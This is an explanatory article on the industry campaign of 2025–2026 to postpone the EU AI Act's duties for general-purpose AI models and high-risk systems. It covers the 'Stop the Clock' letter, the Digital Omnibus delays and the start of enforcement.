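# Industry opposition to the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and the 2025 "stop the clock" campaign

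## The EU's rules for AI models and the July 2025 letter

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply to companies from later dates that vary by subject. In mid-2025, a few weeks before the duties on makers of general-purpose AI models were due to begin, company heads, start-up founders and trade associations asked the EU to postpone parts of the Act. The best-known appeal was the EU AI Champions Initiative's open letter of 3 July 2025, headed "Stop the Clock", in which leaders of European companies asked for a two-year delay.

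The request covered two separate sets of rules. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning software that people put to some use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts these systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems but sets detailed requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. A system can enter this category through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive areas of use such as employment and education, or through Annex I, which lists products already covered by EU safety law. Most other systems are subject to light requirements or none.

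A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. For example, a developer might train a language model that a software company builds into a recruitment tool, which an employer then uses to rank applicants. The developer, as the provider of a GPAI model, must meet the duties in that chapter. The high-risk rules apply to the software company as the provider of a high-risk system and to the employer as its deployer. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

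### What model providers must do

The Act defines a GPAI model by its generality and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation. A model above this threshold may still lack the generality to count, while a smaller one may be general enough. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

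A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A company that adapts another firm's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used for the original, and even then it need only document its own changes. Most businesses that fine-tune another firm's model therefore have no GPAI duties.

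For those inside, the European Commission's online text of *Article 53* sets out four duties:

- The provider keeps technical documentation on the model's design, its training and testing, and the results of its evaluation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers, can ask to see it, and so can national authorities.
- It gives information to downstream companies that want to build the model into their own systems. They must be able to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
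- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must detect and respect the reservations by which rights holders keep their works out of text and data mining.
- It publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers are exempt from this duty and the two documentation duties if they release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary.

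A provider can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission had not yet released when the letter appeared. Once European standards bodies have published harmonised standards for these duties, a provider that follows those standards will be presumed to comply. A provider that uses neither route has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

The Act places four additional duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls GPAI models "with systemic risk" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful or unintended behaviour). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure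 against attack. These duties also apply to providers of open-source models. The European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks such as cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, loss of human control over AI, and incidents with nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material.

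The threshold for GPAI models with systemic risk is 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for GPAI models in general. The law presumes that a model above it has high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and may argue in the notification that the model does not belong in the category. If the Commission disagrees, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

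Both figures still hold. The 10^25 presumption appears unchanged in the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, which reflects the law as of 27 July 2026. The article requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, and pressure to do so has grown. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. A fixed threshold therefore subjects more companies to the heaviest duties each year.

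### The original timetable and the Commission's powers

The Act as adopted spread these rules over two years:

| Date in the original Act | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers, for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the GPAI duties |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules for high-risk systems in the areas of Annex III |
| 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
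| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the products of Annex I |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed both high-risk dates but left the three GPAI dates unchanged.

The original timetable already eased the rules' introduction for GPAI providers in two ways. Models on sale before August 2025 had two more years to comply. New models had to comply at once, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers for the first twelve months. The Commission's FAQ also says that if companies following the Code of Practice did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would regard them as acting in good faith and help them do so. In July 2025, the duties were therefore a month away, and any fine was at least thirteen months away.

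The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. According to the Commission's online text, *Article 91* allows it to request documents and information from a provider and to demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. *Article 93* allows it to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply with such a request can be fined.

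According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €50 million in sales could in theory be fined 30% of a year's turnover. The Commission must find intent or negligence, hear the provider first and keep the fine proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

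The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only where these fall short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. By November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

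### What the letter asked for

The signatories addressed the letter to Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the Commission, and to three of its other members: Valdis Dombrovskis, Stéphane Séjourné and Henna Virkkunen. They open in a friendly tone, writing that Europe is known for a "careful balance between regulation and innovation" and listing "regulatory guardrails" among its advantages, along with its industrial base, talent and research. They welcome the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan and its promise to simplify EU rules. They also invoke Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on EU competitiveness had called for lighter regulation, especially of technology companies.

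The signatories complain that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" are upsetting this balance. They believe this threatens the growth of European AI champions and the ability of all industries to use AI at the scale that global competition requires. Although they complain about EU regulations in general, their remedy concerns only the AI Act. They do not say which of its provisions are unclear, which other laws it overlaps with, how much the problem costs, or which articles they want changed. They mention "detailed proposals" of their own, but the letter does not contain them.

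The signatories' main request is for the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations begin. A clock-stop is a short amending law that postpones the dates on which rules apply without changing their substance. The EU had already used one for its rules on corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence. The signatories want it to cover the duties on high-risk AI systems, due to apply in August 2026, and the duties on GPAI models, due to apply in August 2025. As reasons, they cite the missing Code of Practice for GPAI models and, more generally, guidelines and standards that are still in preparation.

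The signatories welcome talk of postponing the Act's "enforcement", then in the next sentence ask for a pause that applies to "obligations". The difference matters little for high-risk systems. For GPAI models, however, enforcement begins a year after the obligations do, so delaying enforcement alone would have left the obligations in place from August 2025. The requested two-year pause would have moved the start of the GPAI obligations to August 2027, when older models had to comply anyway, and the Annex III rules to August 2028.

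Time was also a problem, because the Commission can only propose such a delay, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have to adopt it. When the letter appeared, the GPAI duties were due to begin in thirty days and the high-risk rules in thirteen months. Adopting a delay before the rules began was therefore realistic for the high-risk rules but hardly for the GPAI duties.

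The signatories give two purposes for the extra time: "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules". Companies that know their duties, or soon will, could use the time to prepare, but simplification means those duties may change before they take effect, and companies that expect this have less reason to prepare. The signatories link the pause to two initiatives the Commission had already announced, a "digital omnibus" package of amendments to EU digital laws and a "digital fitness check" of how those laws work together. They ask for both to bring a "decisive pivot" towards more proportionate and innovation-friendly regulation that benefits small and large companies. They add that a delay, together with a commitment "to prioritise regulatory quality over speed", would send a strong signal to innovators and investors.

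The signatories say that trustworthy AI must be subject to rules, provided the rules are simple and practical. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), stressed that the group did not question the need for a sound legal framework and that its concern was legal certainty. That is a fair reading of the letter's tone, but it covers only half of the request. Clear guidelines and finished standards would have met a concern about certainty, but the signatories also wanted further simplification, which requires changes to the law.

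### Who organised it and who signed

The EU AI Champions Initiative is a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. It launched around the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 with more than 60 companies and now claims over 110 supporting organisations. Not all supporters signed the letter, which has far fewer signatories. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who wrote the coalition's founding statement, signed the letter on its behalf.

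Press reports give different numbers of signatories, from 44 to about 50. An AFP report in The Star, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), gives a figure of 46 top executives. Pinsent Masons counted 50 business leaders, and RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* lists 50 employers. The initiative's website now shows 58 names. The list grew after publication, and reporters may have differed on whom to count, which probably explains most of the variation. Eight names on the website are missing from the RCR Wireless list, including the image-software companies Freepik and Photoroom, the Dutch Startup Association, and ASD, the trade body of the aerospace and defence industries. Four of the 50 entries at RCR Wireless are associations or the initiative itself, and excluding them leaves 46, the same as AFP's number. The figure of 44 may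 come from an earlier version of the list.

Very few of the 58 are known for developing general-purpose models. The clear cases are Mistral, a French developer of language models whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the letter, and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators. ElevenLabs, which builds speech generators, is a less clear case. The Commission's rule of thumb includes language in audio form, but a model that does little besides speak may not be general enough to qualify.

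By far the largest group consists of companies that mainly use AI or build products on top of it. It includes well-known names such as Airbus, Carrefour, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, TotalEnergies, Axa, BNP Paribas, Philips and Siemens Energy, and younger software firms such as Celonis, Langdock, Parloa and Personio. For many of them, the Act's rules for high-risk systems are more pressing than its rules for general-purpose models, which few of them are likely to train. A bank that scores borrowers, a supplier of personnel software or a manufacturer of medical equipment can easily end up with a high-risk system.

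The remaining signatories are the initiative itself and five associations: ASD, the Dutch start-up association, the European AI Forum, the German AI Association and the German Startup Association. Twenty of the 58 people, including Mensch, zu Fürstenberg and Carrefour's Alexandre Bompard, had already signed the 2023 *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*. In it, executives warned that the draft Act would regulate foundation models (roughly, an older term for GPAI models) so heavily that it would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness.

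OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic did not sign the letter. The signatories wrote as leaders of European companies, but a pause on the GPAI duties would have covered American developers as well as Mistral. It would also have disadvantaged signatories that build on other companies' models, because for two more years their suppliers would have had no duty under the Act to give them the documentation that Article 53 requires.

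## What each group asked for and what the EU granted

The large American model developers did not sign the July letter, but associations that represent them had already asked for a delay. So had a group of start-up founders and at least two governments. Nearly all of them spoke of a "pause" or of "stopping the clock", and they used these words for four different things:

- Later application dates, as in a clock-stop. Until the new date, a company owes nothing under the duties.
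- A grace period on enforcement. The duties bind companies on the original date, but the authority does not investigate or fine anyone for a time. A company that ignores them is still breaking the law, and its customers can still point to it.
- Dates tied to standards. The duties begin a set number of months after the relevant technical standards appear, so the length of the delay depends on the people who write the standards.
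- Rewritten duties. Lawmakers change what companies must do or which companies the rules cover. For a company that drops out of the rules, this amounts to a delay without end.

### What the associations and founders wanted

Every group wanted more time for the high-risk rules. They differed over the duties of GPAI providers.

CCIA Europe, which represents computer, communications and internet firms, made one of the broadest requests. In a press release of 26 June 2025, timed for a meeting of EU heads of government, it urged them to postpone the whole Act "until all missing elements are in place". It said the GPAI duties due on 2 August still lacked essential guidance. CCIA set no fixed length for the pause, which would have lasted until the standards and guidance were ready. It also wanted the Commission to "pause and simplify", which went further than a delay.

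The US Chamber of Commerce had taken a similar position on 6 June. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the Chamber, supported delaying the Act but did not say for how long or which chapters the delay should cover. They very probably wanted it to include the GPAI duties, since they complained that the Act burdens GPAI developers most and that most of these developers are American. They also objected to the Act's substance as well as its timing, because key definitions were vague, which a delay would not fix.

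The Federation of German Industries, BDI (2025), was more specific. In the summary of its 15 July paper, BDI asks for at least 24 more months for the high-risk rules and, on GPAI, only for changes to the Code of Practice and the systemic-risk thresholds. In the body of the paper, it also asks for 24 more months for the GPAI duties, to August 2027. When the paper came out, the Commission had already published the Code, and the GPAI duties were due to apply in 18 days.

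According to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, drafted the founders' letter in late June and gathered close to 30 supporters, including Anton Osika of the software start-up Lovable and the investor Harry Stebbings. They asked for a "well-calibrated pause", but Sifted doesn't report how long it would last. One reason given to Sifted, by Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia, was that each member state would have to interpret and enforce divergent rules. That is a real risk for high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise, but it hardly arises for GPAI models, because the Commission alone supervises their providers.

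Three other associations, including the German digital association Bitkom and the employers' confederation BusinessEurope, did not ask for later GPAI dates. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* proposed giving companies that sign the Code of Practice extra time after 2 August 2025 to carry out its measures. It also proposed reviewing the threshold for GPAI models every year and the one for systemic risk every six months. In the longer run, it wanted direct tests of dangerous capabilities to supplement or replace the computing threshold. BusinessEurope's *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025) also asked for a "grace period" for the Code. The AI Office's good-faith policy towards signatories largely met both requests for extra time without any change to the law.

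DIGITALEUROPE, the European federation of digital-industry associations, wanted to change the duties. Its *Digital simplification package* (2025), published on 4 June, proposed exempting GPAI models already on the market unless the provider later modifies them so heavily that they count as new models. Under the Act, the provider of a model released in June 2025 must meet all its GPAI duties by August 2027. Under the proposal, the provider would still have had to adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary by that date, but it would never have had to write the technical documentation or inform the companies that build on the model. DIGITALEUROPE argued that providers might otherwise withdraw older models because compliance would cost more than the models earn. That may be true of some little-used models, but the companies still building on older models need the documentation.

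Bitkom, BDI and BusinessEurope each asked to delay the high-risk rules for both annexes by at least 24 months. DIGITALEUROPE instead asked for each requirement to apply automatically 12 months after its standard was published. It did not expect the full set of standards before December 2026, so the full set of requirements would apply in December 2027 or later. If the standards arrived on time, this would be a shorter delay than the other associations wanted.

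If the standards were not finished, the delay would have had no limit. As a safeguard, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. DIGITALEUROPE and Bitkom both wanted to delete this power, arguing that a second route discourages companies from investing in standards work. That concern is reasonable by itself, but under DIGITALEUROPE's automatic rule, deleting the power would have let slow progress in the standards committees postpone the law indefinitely. Industry experts do much of the drafting in those committees.

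| Group, summer 2025 | GPAI duties | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | 24 months later | 24 months later |
| CCIA Europe | Later, once guidance and standards are ready | Later, once guidance and standards are ready |
| US Chamber (Helzer and Torres) | Probably later, no length given | Later, no length given |
| Founders' letter (Sifted) | General pause, no length reported | General pause, no length reported |
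| BDI | 24 months later, with new systemic-risk thresholds | At least 24 months later, with Annex I products moved to sector laws |
| Bitkom | Original date, with extra time for Code signatories | At least 24 months later |
| BusinessEurope | Original date, with a grace period for the Code | At least 24 months later |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Original date, with most duties lifted for older models | 12 months after each standard |

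Only the July letter and BDI specified how long the GPAI duties should be delayed. The July letter, the campaign's best-known appeal, was therefore not typical of what organised industry wanted for AI models.

### From refusal to the Digital Omnibus

Poland, which then chaired the Council's meetings, made the first formal move on 6 June 2025, when it brought a "stop-the-clock" proposal to the EU's telecommunications ministers. The same day, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, did not rule out postponing some parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready in time. Later that month the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze, and Sifted reports that this inspired Schildt to draft the founders' letter.

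The Commission answered the July letter within a day. On 4 July its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. He was ruling out new concessions, since the Act already gave GPAI providers a year without enforcement. The Commission did not delay the GPAI duties, which began on 2 August 2025.

The Commission's refusal to delay the AI Act lasted four and a half months for the high-risk rules. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would set later dates for high-risk systems under both Annex I and Annex III. The proposal did not postpone the duties for general-purpose AI models, which its explanatory text described as "already applicable".

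Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would apply by 2 December 2027 for Annex III and by 2 August 2028 for Annex I. They would apply sooner if the Commission decided early enough that standards and other support were adequate: six months after that decision for Annex III and 12 months after it for Annex I. This was close to what DIGITALEUROPE had asked for in June, but it allowed less time to prepare for the Annex III rules and let the Commission decide when the support was adequate.

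Industry disliked the mechanism linking dates to standards. CCIA Europe's *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026) called it "complex and arbitrary" and asked for fixed dates. The German AI Association (2026), a signatory of the July letter, welcomed the omnibus as a whole but objected that companies could not plan around such a trigger. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) still considered the link sound in principle but also preferred the two calendar dates. Certainty is a good argument for fixed dates. The associations also had a simpler interest in them, because the trigger could only make the rules apply earlier than the final dates already set.

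By this time, the two associations had also accepted the GPAI timetable. CCIA had asked in June 2025 for the GPAI duties to be postponed, but did not repeat the request in January 2026. In February, DIGITALEUROPE asked for a separate, fast-tracked law to postpone only the high-risk rules. It listed the GPAI duties among those that had applied since August 2025, with a Code of Practice in place of the missing standards.

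DIGITALEUROPE wanted the delay in a separate law because it feared a rushed reform. The delay had to take effect before August 2026, so lawmakers had a strong reason to pass everything attached to it quickly. EU laws in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term had taken about 20 months on average, and the omnibus had less than nine. CCIA was willing to keep the package together unless the talks took too long.

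Lawmakers did keep it together, and it took effect six days before the Annex III rules had been due to apply. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, and negotiators reached an agreement with the Council in early May. The European Parliament (2026) then approved the agreed text on 16 June. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the text was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

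### The result in months

The final law dropped the trigger and kept the two calendar dates. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator, lists the new timetable. Set against the July letter, it looks like this:

| Rules | Original date | Date under the letter's request | Date in the final law | Delay granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI duties, new models | 2 August 2025 | August 2027 | 2 August 2025 | None |
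| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | August 2029, if the request covers them | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The third row needs a caveat because the signatories may not have had Annex I products in mind. They wrote of high-risk duties due in August 2026, and only the Annex III duties were due then. Either way, they got two thirds of the delay they wanted for Annex III and no delay for GPAI models.

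The omnibus also contains a short grace period that the letter had not requested. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. This duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had four more months, until 2 December 2026. CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE had both asked for twelve months and a wider scope, and CCIA wanted the grace period to cover new systems too. The Commission had proposed six months, which lawmakers cut to four.

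The same law adds two practices to the Act's list of prohibitions, and these bans also took effect on 2 December 2026. For such reasons, the National Law Review warned companies against treating the omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation. A bank with a credit-scoring system has gained 16 months to comply, but the developer of the language model behind that system has gained no time unless it also sells its own generative system. In that case, the developer may have had four more months to mark the generative system's output.

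### Demands in 2026 and the start of enforcement

The campaign continued while lawmakers negotiated. A joint statement by 45 associations and an article by seven chief executives in May 2026 added to the pressure for lighter rules.

One company, Meta, still wanted the GPAI duties paused. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a two-page submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for a pause of the full Act, expressly including the GPAI duties, until at least August 2028. The submission names no author, but Lobbyregister's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2026) shows that Meta's German subsidiary, Facebook Germany GmbH, sent it to the federal digital ministry on 26 March 2026.

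Meta went further than the July letter's signatories, who had asked for a delay before the GPAI duties began. It asked lawmakers to suspend duties that had applied for almost eight months and restart them three years after their original date. Meta wanted to use the time for a "competitiveness-driven review" of the whole framework, so the pause was also a way to get the duties rewritten. It also proposed that the AI Office, like national authorities, have a legal mandate to enforce the Act in the spirit of innovation.

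The omnibus contains no such suspension. Enforcement of the GPAI duties began on schedule in August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information that month.

### How far the campaign caused the outcome

Lobbying for a pause began well before the July letter. Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026) shows that Meta listed a pause in the Act's implementation among its aims and sent a paper on the subject to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025, 18 days before Poland made its proposal to EU ministers. Members of the Bundestag received the paper on 23 May, and the economics ministry received it on 13 June. Bitkom sent its own recommendations to the Bundestag's parliamentary groups on 17 June, according to Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des AI Acts* (2026).

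Meta declared in the German lobby register that it spent between €1.37 and €1.38 million on lobbying in 2024, across all subjects. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors and criticises corporate lobbying, put the digital industry's spending on lobbying the EU at €151 million a year in 2025, about a third more than in 2023. These figures are evidence of effort and access, but not of whether a paper or meeting changed an official's decision. The German register also covers only one of the 27 member states.

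There were also fewer independent voices than the number of organisations suggests. DIGITALEUROPE, Bitkom and BDI used almost identical paragraphs to argue that Annex I products belong under sector laws. Meta is a member of Bitkom, which is itself a member of DIGITALEUROPE. Meta also belongs to the German Startup Association, which signed the July letter. This overlap is not improper, since associations exist to coordinate their members.

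Late standards explain the outcome better than lobbying does. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which still lacked standards, and left unchanged the GPAI duties, for which a Code of Practice had by then been published. If industry pressure alone had decided the outcome, the GPAI duties would have been an obvious place for a concession, because they apply to some of the world's richest companies. The EU may also have left them unchanged in July 2025 because it could hardly have amended the law in thirty days. That constraint no longer applied in 2026, when lawmakers were already considering an amending law, Meta had asked them to include the GPAI duties, and enforcement was still several months away.

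For the same reason, US pressure does not easily explain the postponement. The US mission to the EU objected to the GPAI Code of Practice in April 2025, and the Chamber of Commerce complained chiefly on behalf of American model developers, but their main concern was the part of the Act that the EU did not postpone. American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to simplify its digital laws in general.

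Member states had more direct influence because no delay could pass without the Council's approval. Poland and Sweden had both called for a delay before the July letter appeared, and Virkkunen had raised the possibility four weeks before it, so the letter cannot have put the idea on the agenda. It may have helped those who already favoured a delay, but the Commission rejected its demand on GPAI models and never adopted the two-year length it proposed.

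Industry's influence is easiest to see in the details of the high-risk delay. The associations objected to the Commission's proposed trigger for applying the rules, and the final law has fixed dates instead. This is limited evidence of their influence, since national authorities also had reasons to want a predictable timetable, and lawmakers ignored the same associations on marking AI-generated content. Most likely, missing standards made some postponement of the high-risk rules hard to avoid, and companies and sympathetic governments helped bring it about sooner and with firmer dates than the Commission first intended.

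## The argument that the rules were not ready

Supporters of a delay most often argued that companies could not follow rules the EU itself had not finished. The Act "is not ready", Helzer and Torres wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce in June 2025. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, quote a blunter line from the founders' letter: "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". The argument has three premises:

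1. Companies need official guidance before they can comply.
2. The guidance was missing or late.
3. The right remedy is to postpone the duties.

The guidance for GPAI models consists of the Code of Practice, the Commission's guidelines and the template for the training summary, while the guidance for high-risk systems is mainly harmonised standards. The argument is much stronger for high-risk systems, because their providers need the guidance more and have waited far longer for it.

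### Whether companies needed guidance

For GPAI models, Caroli and Uuk disputed the first premise on 10 July 2025. They pointed out that the duties are in the Act itself, that the Code is voluntary, and that companies had known the start date since mid-2024. They are right about the law, though neither is neutral. Caroli had advised Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and took part in drafting the Code.

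The Act leaves some gaps that a company cannot fill alone. Providers must publish their training summary on the AI Office's template, so they could not finish one before the template existed. A firm that fine-tuned another company's model could not tell from the Act whether it had become a provider, because the threshold, one third of the computation used to train the original model, comes from the guidelines. But most of the remaining work did not depend on guidance. For example, a developer can record how it trained and tested a model without an official form. Many developers of the most capable models had published safety frameworks by early 2025, according to Caroli and Uuk.

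Providers of high-risk systems need more help because the Act states its aims in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that sells exam-scoring software, for example, has to decide how robust its system must be, how to test it and what counts as adequate human oversight. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out its own answers, but small companies often cannot. *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance on their behalf, calls harmonised standards their "only clear path" to showing compliance. Legally that is an overstatement, since companies may use other methods, but it is probably close to the truth for a firm of twenty people.

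### The late Code of Practice

The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began. The guidelines followed on 18 July, according to King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), and the template came out later that month.

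The signatories of the July letter were therefore right on 3 July that the Code had not been published, but it came out a week later. Providers had about three weeks with the Code before their duties began, instead of the three months they had expected.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Industry objected mainly to the drafts' requirements. In April 2025 Bitkom and 14 other national associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient in *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. They complained of heavy reporting obligations and legal uncertainty for companies that fine-tune models. In May ten associations, including CCIA Europe, made more specific objections in EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*. They wanted to remove the requirement to involve outside parties in risk assessments, simplify notification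 and reporting, and drop copyright measures that they believed went beyond the Act.

Industry critics got part of what they wanted. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared the four drafts of the code of practice. They found that the final text dropped whistleblower protection and a requirement for adequacy assessments. It kept outside evaluation of new models with systemic risk, except for models "similarly safe" to ones that already comply. The Commission's guidelines then settled most of the uncertainty about fine-tuning.

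These negotiations help to explain the delay. Caroli and Uuk attribute it partly to growing criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. They report that the drafters spent the last two months trying to accommodate industry, including in workshops open only to model providers. If so, the Code was late partly because companies were getting some of the changes they had asked for. The delay is still not their fault, since consultations are held to hear objections and most signatories of the July letter do not develop GPAI models.

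### Who signed the Code

Once the Code was out, developers could judge whether it was workable. Kroet (2025) reported that it had 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, on 1 August, the day before the duties began. According to the Commission's page, 21 companies signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

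Mistral signed the Code within a month of asking for a two-year pause. Black Forest Labs, the only other July letter signatory that clearly develops GPAI models, is also on the Commission's list. Both companies evidently concluded that they could follow the Code, which weakens the claim that the GPAI rules were unworkable.

Companies that signed the Code of Practice did not necessarily like the rules. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing therefore made sense even for a company that still wanted a delay. *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (Chatham House, 2025) reports that Google signed while warning that the Code risked slowing the development and use of AI in Europe.

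Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures that went beyond the Act, according to Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Kaplan also said that the Code's "over-reach" would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe. He was objecting to a finished text, so a later start date would not have answered his objections.

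### The late standards for high-risk systems

Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the harmonised standards for high-risk systems at the Commission's request. The Commission originally wanted them by the end of April 2025. When the European DIGITAL SME Alliance wrote its letter, only 15 of the 45 standards had appeared, and the Alliance expected nearly half to miss the original start date of August 2026. Governments agreed that there was a problem. Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reports that a note of 23 September 2025 from Denmark, which then chaired the Council, confirmed the delay.

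The standards were difficult to write from the start because the standards bodies work by consensus and had to turn broad legal aims, such as human oversight, into requirements that a company can test. Torchio and Goodger put the expected drafting time at up to three years. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil-society groups wrote that industry actors were "mainly responsible" for the delay, but they cited no evidence. Even if they were right, the small firms that most need the standards probably did not cause the delay.

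The standards have no firm completion date. The Commission's omnibus proposal allowed six months of preparation before a final start date in December 2027, so the Commission presumably expected usable standards by mid-2027.

Other forms of support were missing. According to the Alliance, only one member state had an operational regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision. Only eight of the 27 had designated authorities to supervise the market. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also found slow progress on standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The first two premises therefore hold for high-risk systems.

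Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report the letter's signatories had invoked, drew a similar distinction in a speech on 16 September 2025. He said that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines "have clarified responsibilities" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*). He wanted to pause only the next stage, the high-risk rules, "until we better understand the drawbacks". This condition is vaguer than waiting for standards, because nobody can say when the EU will understand the drawbacks well enough, and some may appear only once companies apply the rules.

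### Whether postponement was the right remedy

For GPAI models, the 24-month pause the signatories wanted was out of proportion to the problem, since the Code was ten weeks late. A few months of leniency would have made up for the lost preparation time, and the Act already provided a year without fines. Caroli and Uuk also argued that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared in good faith, since their competitors would have avoided the cost of preparing.

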